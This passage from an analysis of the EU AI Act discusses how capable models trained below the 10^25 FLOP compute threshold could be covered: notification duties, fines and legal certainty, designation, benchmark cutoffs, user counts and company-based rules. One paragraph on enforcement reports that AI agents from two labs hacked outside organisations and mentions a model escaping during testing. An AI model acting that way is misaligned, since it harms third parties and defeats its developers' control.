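Before opening a case, the Commission can also order urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there appears to be an infringement and a risk of serious damage. The technology trade association CCIA Europe objected to the draft in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026), arguing that the Act grants such powers only for AI systems. The Commission kept the power anyway. A late notification alone would hardly be urgent enough to justify using it.

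So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the first requests, in late August, covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Dozens of companies received them, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their extra duties. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could restrict or recall models in extreme cases.

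Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic as the first real test of the rules. The companies' agents had hacked outside organisations, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. The Commission doesn't appear to have opened any case over a missed notification, for models above or below the threshold.

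The AI Office also has few people to look for unnotified models. The responsible unit had 36 staff shortly before its enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The 2026 amendments require "adequate resources" for the Office but leave the amount to the EU budget. The Office has set up tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and a separate reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. It will probably learn about most unnotified models through these channels or from public benchmark results.

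The power to request information is probably the most useful one against a provider below the threshold. It is usually clear whether a company answered a question about its benchmark scores, even when it is debatable whether its model matches the best ones. A company can be fined for refusing to answer (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*) or for giving a misleading answer.

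### How clear a rule must be before anyone can be fined

Under the EU principle of legal certainty, people must be able to work out what the law requires of them. In *Gondrand Frères* (1981), a customs dispute, the Court of Justice held that rules imposing charges must be clear and precise enough for those who pay to know their obligations. In *Könecke* (1984), it held that even a non-criminal penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis.

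But the Court tolerates a good deal of vagueness. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about a cartel of heating-pipe makers, it accepted that a rule can be foreseeable even if a company needs a lawyer to work out the consequences. It expects businesses to take particular care in assessing the risks of what they do. *AC-Treuhand* (2015) is even less favourable to a provider. The Court upheld fines on a consultancy that had helped run a cartel without selling any of the products involved. EU judges hadn't yet ruled on that kind of participation when the consultancy took part, but the Court thought the firm should have expected its conduct to be illegal.

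The Commission could argue that a provider is in the same position as the consultancy, because it knows from the Act that capabilities matter and can hire experts to compare its model with others. The argument would be strong against a company that trained a model below the threshold, found that it beat every rival on nearly every serious test, and advertised it as the best in the world. Such a model would be in the leading group whichever benchmarks were chosen, and the company could hardly claim not to know that.

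In close cases, though, a court would probably find the duty too uncertain to support a fine. AC-Treuhand's lawyers could have worked out the likely answer from the purpose of cartel law. A lawyer whose client's model is one point ahead of a rival on one index and two points behind on another can't do the same, because the answer depends on which test applies, and nobody has decided that.

### Can a provider rely on the Guidelines?

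A provider charged with failing to notify would also cite footnotes 6 and 7 of the Guidelines, in which the Commission describes compute thresholds as the only triggers. It could base several arguments on them, some much stronger than others.

In *Dansk Rørindustri*, the Court held that the Commission may not depart from its own published rules of practice in an individual case without reasons compatible with equal treatment. In *Expedia* (2012), which involved a Commission notice on minor agreements between companies, the Court added that departing from such a notice could also breach legitimate expectations. These notices concerned how the Commission uses its discretion, for example over which cases to pursue. The Commission has likewise stated that it will base enforcement on the Guidelines, but it can't use them to remove a duty that the Parliament and the Council enacted.

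The protection of legitimate expectations is a separate defence that requires precise, unconditional and consistent assurances from an authorised source. Footnote 7 is precise, and it comes from the only body that can enforce these rules. It is less clearly unconditional, since it applies only until the Commission adopts a delegated act, and the Guidelines state that each case needs its own assessment. The Commission is also not entirely consistent, because other passages treat capability as a condition in its own right. Under *Krücken* (1988), nobody can rely on an expectation that contradicts a precise provision of EU law, but the Commission would have some trouble arguing that Article 52(1) is precise after reading it differently for years.

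The provider's best defence is probably that a fine requires intent or negligence. In *Schenker* (2013), freight companies in Austria tried to avoid fines for a cartel by arguing that their lawyers and a national competition authority had thought it lawful. The Court rejected this defence, partly because the national authority had no power to declare that an agreement complied with EU competition law. A provider that follows the Guidelines is relying on the Commission, which would also impose the fine, so it is hard to see how the provider could be negligent.

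So while the footnotes stand, a provider can fairly safely rely on them to avoid a fine, but not to establish that it had no duty. A court could find that the provider should have notified and still cancel the fine. The Commission may amend or withdraw the Guidelines. A provider whose model still matched the best models would then have to reconsider whether to notify. It would presumably get some time to do so, because a fine for the period before the change would raise the same objections.

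### One missed notification

Suppose a company with a turnover of €100 million trains a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP and releases it in the EU on 1 February 2027 without notifying the Commission. In the summer, the AI Office tests the model and gives it 161 points on a capability index, one point more than a plausible reference model. The Office decides that the company should have notified the Commission by the middle of February.

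The model's training compute is less than half the threshold, so the presumption of high-impact capabilities doesn't apply, and the Commission has to prove that the model was among the most advanced. If the model were above 10^25 FLOP, the provider would have to produce evidence that it wasn't. EU courts apply the presumption of innocence in competition cases that can lead to fines, and there is no obvious reason to treat fines under the AI Act differently. Any reasonable doubt would therefore favour the company.

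| What the Commission has to prove | How the company could answer |
|---|---|
| The duty covers models below the threshold | The Guidelines list only compute thresholds |
| The reference model was among the most advanced in February | The Commission chose it months later |
| The company's model matched it | Other benchmarks put the model lower, and the lead is smaller than the test error |
| The company missed the deadline | Its own tests before release showed no match |
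| It acted intentionally or negligently | It followed the Commission's published advice |

The third row shows how little a one-point lead proves. Suppose each score has a 90% range of three points either way, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.8. If the errors are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of

√(1.8² + 1.8²) ≈ 2.6 points

A measured lead of one point then gives about a 65% chance that the model is really at least as good as the reference. To be 95% sure, the Commission would need a lead of more than four points. But if "match" included any model no more than three points behind, the same one-point lead would make a match 94% likely. The definition of a match could therefore decide the case even if nobody disputed the scores.

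The company would have at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. If the reference model belongs to a competitor, the detailed test results could be business secrets, and the Commission could restrict access to the company's outside lawyers and technical experts. The company would then have to rely on those outside experts, rather than the engineers who built its model, to check the comparison.

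If the Commission won, the extra safety duties would be backdated along with the duty to notify. The company could start evaluating the model and assessing its risks in the summer, but it would already have missed those duties since February. The Commission could treat each missed duty as a further breach, although the objection from legal certainty applies just as much to these duties.

The company could also face this risk for a long time. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, but for a continuing breach the five years begin only when the breach ends. If failing to notify is a continuing breach, and the company finally notifies in February 2028, the Commission has until February 2033. Each request for information restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten, not counting time spent in court. It is unclear whether the breach would end earlier if other models overtook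 this one.

A cautious Commission would probably not bring this case. It could instead designate the model, which would impose the safety duties from that day without the Commission having to prove that the company had done anything wrong.

### The case for letting providers judge for themselves

Companies already have to judge for themselves whether they comply with vague rules. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition. Its third paragraph exempts an agreement if it improves production, distribution or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains no unnecessary restrictions, and doesn't eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned. None of these conditions sets a numerical threshold, yet a company that wrongly concludes its agreement is exempt can be fined up to 10%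 of its turnover.

Until 2004, companies that wanted this exemption had to notify their agreements to the Commission. This created far more paperwork than the Commission could handle and took up time that officials could have spent on secret cartels. Regulation 1/2003 abolished the notification system from 1 May 2004. Since then, companies have judged their own agreements, and the authorities check them afterwards. If businesses can decide whether consumers get a "fair share", a laboratory whose staff measure AI models as their job should be able to decide whether its own model is among the best.

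A vague standard can make the duty harder to evade. A company that knows the exact test can tune its model to finish just below the threshold, but under a general standard it has to leave a wider margin. The provider also has the weights, the training logs and the unpublished test results, so it is better able than the Commission to make the first judgement.

The AI Act itself uses self-assessment for AI systems. Systems listed in Annex III, such as software for sorting job applications, normally count as high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a provider can conclude that its system isn't high-risk because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. Article 6(4) requires the provider to document that assessment before the system goes on the market, register the system, and hand over the documentation if a national authority asks.

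The 2026 amendments didn't reword either paragraph, but they removed one item from the information a provider has to register: the short summary of why it considers the system not to be high-risk. The provider still keeps the full assessment on file, and an authority can ask for it.

### Where the comparisons fail

Competition law became workable partly because companies had past decisions and official guidance to consult. By 2004, the Commission and the courts had been deciding cases for more than 40 years, and the Commission had published long guidelines on the exemption. It had also exempted whole categories of agreement. For example, a typical agreement between a manufacturer and a distributor is exempt if each has a market share of no more than 30% and the agreement contains none of the banned clauses. Most companies with ordinary agreements never have to apply the four vague conditions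 in full. A provider below the compute threshold has no decided cases on what counts as matching the most advanced models, and no score below which it can be sure the duty doesn't apply.

The burden of proof also falls on the opposite party. In competition law, once the authority has shown that an agreement restricts competition, a company relying on the exemption has to show that the agreement meets the four conditions. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the company loses. For a model below the threshold, the Commission loses if the comparison of capabilities is evenly balanced. Uncertainty about the four conditions therefore makes competition law stricter, while uncertainty about capability weakens the duty to notify.

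Companies also have more time to apply competition law. They can spend months examining an agreement before signing it, and market shares usually change slowly. If a market share rises above 30% during a distribution agreement, the exemption generally continues for two more calendar years. An AI provider may have two weeks from a test result to decide whether it must notify, and a rival's release can change the answer within that period.

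Article 6 is a closer comparison, but its test is easier to apply. A provider knows what its own system does, so it can judge whether the system only prepares a task for a human to finish. To judge whether its model matches the most advanced ones, a provider also needs to know about other companies' models, some of which it can test only through a paid interface. Article 6 also starts from a published list, so a provider of recruitment software knows that its product is on the list and that it needs a reason to be treated differently. Nothing prompts the provider of a below-threshold model to make an assessment.

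There is also little experience of how Article 6 works. The amendments postponed the rules for systems listed in Annex III until 2 December 2027, so providers haven't yet had to defend such assessments to an authority.

### What would make the duty definite

The best way to give providers a clear standard is to publish a dated test. For example, the Commission could issue a version that fixes the benchmarks, token limits and software for every model released in the first half of 2027. A later version wouldn't change the status of a model already on the market unless its provider trained it further. An updated version of the index that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed is an obvious starting point.

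Regular updates would be hard to adopt in time. Each would need a delegated act from the Commission, and under Article 97 the Parliament and the Council have three months to object, which either can extend by another three. If the test were revised every six months, the next revision could be due before the current one took effect. The delegated act could instead fix the method and a mechanical rule for updating the cutoff, for example setting it at the level of the fifth-best public model on 1 January and 1 July. The AI Office would then only have to publish the result.

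That result should include the reference model's name, exact version and score. Companies update and withdraw their models, so the score has to stay fixed even if nobody can run the test on that version again. A fixed score also removes one source of error, because the new model has to reach a set number rather than beat another uncertain measurement.

However, a fixed line becomes outdated quickly. The best score on Epoch AI's index has recently been rising by about eight points every six months, so a model could reach the line in June and still be well behind the best. Covering such a model is a tolerable mistake if reaching the line creates only a presumption, as the compute threshold does. The provider would notify and argue in the same document that its model was no longer among the most advanced.

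An error margin would work best if it applied to fines and not to the duty to notify. Suppose the line is 160 and the test has the same three-point range as before. Every provider whose model scores 160 or more would have to notify, but the Commission would fine only those that failed to do so when their model scored at least 163. A model whose true level was exactly 160 would then have about a 5% chance of scoring high enough to expose its provider to a fine. Providers whose models scored at least 160 but below 163 would still know they had to notify, and the Commission could send a reminder to any that didn't.

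Providers of weak models need an easy way to show that the duty doesn't apply to them, such as the short first test that Hobbhahn and colleagues suggested. The Commission could promise not to fine a provider that ran the test properly and got a low score, even if someone later found a way to get a higher one. The promise should not hold if the provider omitted higher scores it already had, or if the model scored low because it ran out of tokens. Otherwise, the easiest way to comply would be to run the test badly.

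The remaining feature, a written record, would be useful even without an official test. Before release, a provider that decided not to notify would write and date a document giving its compute estimate, the scores and settings it used, the models it used for comparison, and its reasons. Article 6(4) already requires something similar for AI systems. An authority can check in a day whether such a document exists, but may need months to decide whether a model was among the best in the world. An honest record would also be good evidence that the provider wasn't negligent.

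The Act requires ordinary providers to document their training compute but not to compare their models with rivals', and it exempts many open-source providers from technical documentation. The Commission therefore couldn't make this record compulsory through the Guidelines, and a binding duty would need an amendment to the Act. In the meantime, the Commission could recommend keeping the record and ask for it in information requests, and a sensible provider near the top of the rankings would keep one anyway.

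With all of these features, the case of the company with the 161-point model would be quick to decide. The Commission would publish a line of 160 before the release, the company would run the official test and get 161, and it would have to notify the Commission by the middle of February. If it didn't, the Commission could prove the breach from the company's own test log. But because the score was below 163, the company would get a reminder instead of a fine.

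## What other rules could bring efficient models under the law?

The Commission can already designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, without relying on the provider to judge its own model. It could also use a delegated act to add a benchmark score to the law or move the compute threshold. Lawmakers could base the rules on the number of users or on the company behind the model. An official benchmark score, with designation for the models it misses, looks like the best combination, because the other options would either miss most of the efficient models or bring in many weak ones.

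| Rule | Would it reach a capable model below 10^25 FLOP? | Would the provider know in advance? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation | Yes, if the Commission finds it | No | Staff time for every case |
| Official benchmark score | Yes | Yes, once it has tested the model | Frequent updates |
| Higher compute threshold | No | Yes | More capable models escape |
| Lower compute threshold | Sometimes | Yes | Many weak models to process |
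| Number of users | Only if the model is popular | Roughly | Regular reporting by providers |
| Rules for companies | Only if the company qualifies | Yes | New legislation |

### Designation by the Commission

The Commission must consider seven criteria before it designates a model. Holistic AI's *Annex XIII* reproduces them, and the table applies them to a hypothetical mixture-of-experts model that matches the best models on the market.

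| Criterion | The invented model | Does it favour designation? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 600 billion, of which 40 billion are active | Somewhat |
| Quality or size of the training data | 15 trillion tokens | Somewhat |
| Training compute, or its cost, duration or energy use | 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
| Types of input and output | Text only | Neither way |
| Benchmarks, adaptability, autonomy and tools | Level with the best models | Strongly |
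| Reach in the EU market | 4,000 registered business users | Not much |
| Registered end-users | 2 million | Somewhat |

Annex XIII doesn't weight its criteria, so the Commission could designate this model for its capabilities despite the low compute. Having 10,000 business users would create a presumption of high market impact, but the model still wouldn't be classified as having systemic risk until the Commission designated it.

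The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts the Commission recruited to advise on the Act. The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the panel send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk or meets the conditions in Article 51. SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires a majority of the members to agree, which means 31 votes on a full panel. Article 52(4), on designation, mentions only alerts about a concrete risk. If the panel found only that an efficient model matched the best ones, the Commission could still designate it on its own initiative.

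Designation suits unusual models because officials can look at all the evidence instead of a single score. It is also fair to the provider, whose extra duties begin only when the Commission informs it. But the Commission has to find the model first, which may not happen until well after release. For an open-weight model that could be too late, since nobody can recall copies already downloaded. The AI Office has few people to search for such models, so the panel's alerts could be valuable.

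The Commission doesn't appear to have designated any model. Some unofficial websites have reported a designation decision from May 2026, but the Commission has not confirmed it.

A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months. If the Commission designates a model on 1 March 2027, for example, the provider can make its request from 1 September. The provider has to give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. It could probably show that newer models had overtaken its own.

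The provider's right to request reassessment is limited. Under the European Commission's text of Article 52(5), the Commission has to take the request into account but "may decide" whether to reassess, and it has no deadline. If, for example, it reassesses the model and confirms the designation on 1 December 2027, the provider has to wait until 1 June 2028 to ask again. A model that is less capable than newer ones could also keep its designation because it has many users.

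### An official benchmark score

A delegated act could create a presumption that models reaching a given score on an official test have high-impact capabilities. This would address the condition in Article 51(1)(a) directly, regardless of how a developer achieved the score. It would probably also end the argument over notification, because the Commission's footnotes treat compute thresholds as the only triggers "in the absence of a delegated act", so a benchmark threshold in such an act could also trigger notification. The main difficulty would be keeping the test up to date.

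The Commission has had much of the preparatory work since 2025. Its Joint Research Centre ran a pool of outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025, and they wrote six reports on classifying models (European Commission, 2025). One report contains the benchmark index that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed.

The political debate has mostly been about the compute threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on local firms. France's best-known AI company, Mistral, had probably passed 10^25 FLOP with Mistral Large 2. Experts including deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and wanted to add a rebuttal mechanism. Article 52(2) already lets providers contest their classification "exceptionally", so the experts presumably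 had an easier procedure in mind.

The Commission planned to brief EU governments on 18 September 2025. It preferred not to tie the change to its broader simplification of EU digital law, and the Digital Omnibus did not alter the threshold.

In February 2026, LexisNexis reported on the internal note in which the Commission kept the threshold review among the year's priorities and de-prioritised the systemic-risk criteria. It was unclear whether the Commission still meant to adopt the de-prioritised items that year. If those criteria are the ones in Annex XIII, as seems likely, the Commission put the compute threshold ahead of the part of the law best suited to efficient models. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, and in May the Commission described the threshold on its website as under review.

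As of early December 2026, the Commission appears not to have adopted a delegated act on the threshold or benchmarks. Even if it adopted one in January 2027, the objection period could last until July. There is also no official European standard for testing these models. The European Parliament notes that, as of October, the Commission hadn't asked the standards bodies to write any for general-purpose models.

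### Industry's request for an optional test

Some in the industry would also prefer to measure capability. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned 2025 submission in the German parliament's lobby register, calls capability evaluations the best metric. It supports using compute for now because benchmarks become too easy, change often and aren't standardised. It therefore proposes a capability test as an optional alternative to the compute threshold.

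This would help a company that used a lot of compute to train a mediocre model, and it seems fair to let that company show its results. But if providers could choose which test applied to them, the option would do nothing about efficient models, because a provider below 10^25 FLOP is already outside the presumption and would have no reason to choose a test that might bring it in.

The submission is more specific about modified models, which it argues shouldn't count as more capable if they perform no better than the original in most of the relevant benchmark categories. It suggests six categories, including scientific reasoning, software engineering and autonomous use of tools. This test is too generous for a law about systemic risk, because a model that only matched the original in four categories wouldn't count as more capable even if it were far better at software engineering and working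 autonomously.

### Moving the compute threshold

The European Commission explains in its FAQ that it can change the compute threshold by delegated act, whereas amending most of the Act requires the full legislative procedure. A new threshold would be easy to apply, and providers could take it into account before training.

The same industry submission proposes raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, on the grounds that the current one covers less capable models than lawmakers intended. The definition of high-impact capabilities supports this because it refers to the most advanced models. As the leading developers use more compute, a fixed threshold covers a growing number of models that are no longer among the most advanced. Epoch AI projected that about 30 models would exceed even 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, more than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues wanted a threshold to identify.

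However, a higher threshold would leave out more of the efficient models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so reaching 10^26 FLOP would take

10^26 / (6 × 104 × 10^9) ≈ 1.6 × 10^14 tokens

That is 160 trillion tokens, almost five times as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. Kimi K3 is probably above the current threshold and would almost certainly be below the new one. GPT-5, one of the leading models of 2025, would also be below the new threshold if Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP is about right. Raising the threshold makes sense only if the Commission also has a good way to find capable models below it.

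Lowering the threshold would bring in weak models along with efficient ones. A threshold of 4 × 10^24 FLOP would cover Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and gpt-oss-120b, but it would miss DeepSeek's V4-Flash, at about 2.5 × 10^24. It would also cover Llama 3.1 70B, a much weaker model from 2024. Meta trained that model with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, more than Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, so any threshold low enough to include Kimi K2.5 also includes Llama 3.1 70B. The providers of such weak models would all have to notify the Commission and argue that they should be exempt, and the AI Office would have to read their arguments.

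Any compute threshold can also discourage useful work on models just below it. The industry submission warned that companies might avoid minor safety modifications if the extra training would take a model over the threshold. It was objecting to a draft rule that added the original model's compute to the modification's. The Commission later dropped that rule, but an original provider whose model is close to the threshold has the same incentive.

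### The argument from technological neutrality

A more basic criticism is that the law shouldn't count compute at all. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue that the thresholds depart from the principle that rules should not favour one technology over another. They wrote it for the think tank CERRE, in a project that had support or input from Amazon, Microsoft and others.

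Meyers and colleagues add that companies and officials put their effort into working out whether a model crosses the threshold, instead of whether it has the characteristics that justify regulating it. Companies may also spend money on gaming the FLOP count.

They think lawmakers were originally more worried about missing dangerous models than about including harmless ones. One sign is that the Commission can add a model to the class more easily than a provider can have one removed. But they suggest that concern about European competitiveness may now be pushing policymakers the other way.

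Their criticism of the threshold's effects is convincing. It applies less well to the Act as a whole, where compute determines the duty to notify only if the Commission's reading of Article 52 is right. As Heim and Koessler noted, compute also still has the practical advantage that a developer can estimate it before training.

Meyers and colleagues also describe a gap in incident reporting. The provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has no duty under the Act to report serious incidents, even if someone dies because of a product built on its model. If that product isn't a high-risk system, the only reporting duty falls on the product's provider, under general product rules.

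Lawmakers could cover efficient models by requiring every provider of a general-purpose model to report serious incidents it learns about. No one would have to rank the models, and the AI Office could use the reports to decide which ones to examine. But the reports would come only after harm had occurred, and small open-source developers often don't know who is using their models.

### Counting users

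Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) argue in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another of the JRC studies, that a model can affect society because many people use it, even if it isn't especially advanced. For example, if millions of people talk every day to a model with a slight political bias, the combined effect on public opinion could be large.

CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, for example through a chatbot, an image generator or a programming interface. Under the proposal, providers would report it to the AI Office every month, which should be fairly cheap because most already track their users. Providers with only a few thousand users would be exempt, while a model with millions could face extra oversight.

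The EU's Digital Services Act already works in a similar way, putting extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot that the Commission designated under that law (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). But the Digital Services Act regulates the service, not how companies build or train the models behind it. Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank interface, concludes that the AI Act is still needed for that, according to a summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

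User numbers are a poor way to find efficient models. A new model has no users on the day of its release, when the AI Office would most like to know about it. People who download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers don't register with the provider, so a widely used model could have almost no recorded users. Conversely, a model can gain millions of users overnight if the company behind a popular chatbot switches them to it.

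Röttger and colleagues' proposal would also bring more providers under the rules, and CADE notes that regulators would need expertise in problems such as bias and misinformation. The proposal is better suited to addressing those problems than to identifying models that match the most advanced ones. The Commission can already update the user criteria in Annex XIII by delegated act, but requiring every provider to report its user numbers each month would probably require an amendment to the Act.

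### Regulating the company

The rules could also apply to a developer as a whole. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) mentions "developer-focused governance" as one possible response to efficient training and distillation. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology platforms, already requires companies to notify the Commission within two months of meeting thresholds for size and number of users. California's 2025 law on frontier AI considers both compute and company size, applying its strictest duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

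The EU could apply the extra duties to large developers rather than to individual models. A large developer has many models and replaces them often, but its size changes slowly, so it would know well in advance that the rules applied to it and could set up one safety programme for everything it trained. Such rules would also cover a small model distilled from a larger one that the company never released. For instance, if the duties applied to every general-purpose model from a company that had already passed 10^25 FLOP, they would cover OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which was trained with less than half that compute.

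A company-based rule could miss an efficient newcomer entirely. The chip time for DeepSeek-V3 cost about $5.5 million, which a company with little revenue and no earlier frontier model could raise from investors. The rule would also cover a large developer's weakest models, such as a small one for phones. Lawmakers could exempt models that are clearly behind the best, but then they would need a capability test again.

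EU lawmakers would also have to pass new legislation, because the Act attaches these duties to models and the Commission's delegated powers over classification cover only the thresholds, benchmarks, indicators and Annex XIII. The Digital Omnibus on AI took a little over six months from proposal to adoption, which is quick for an EU law.
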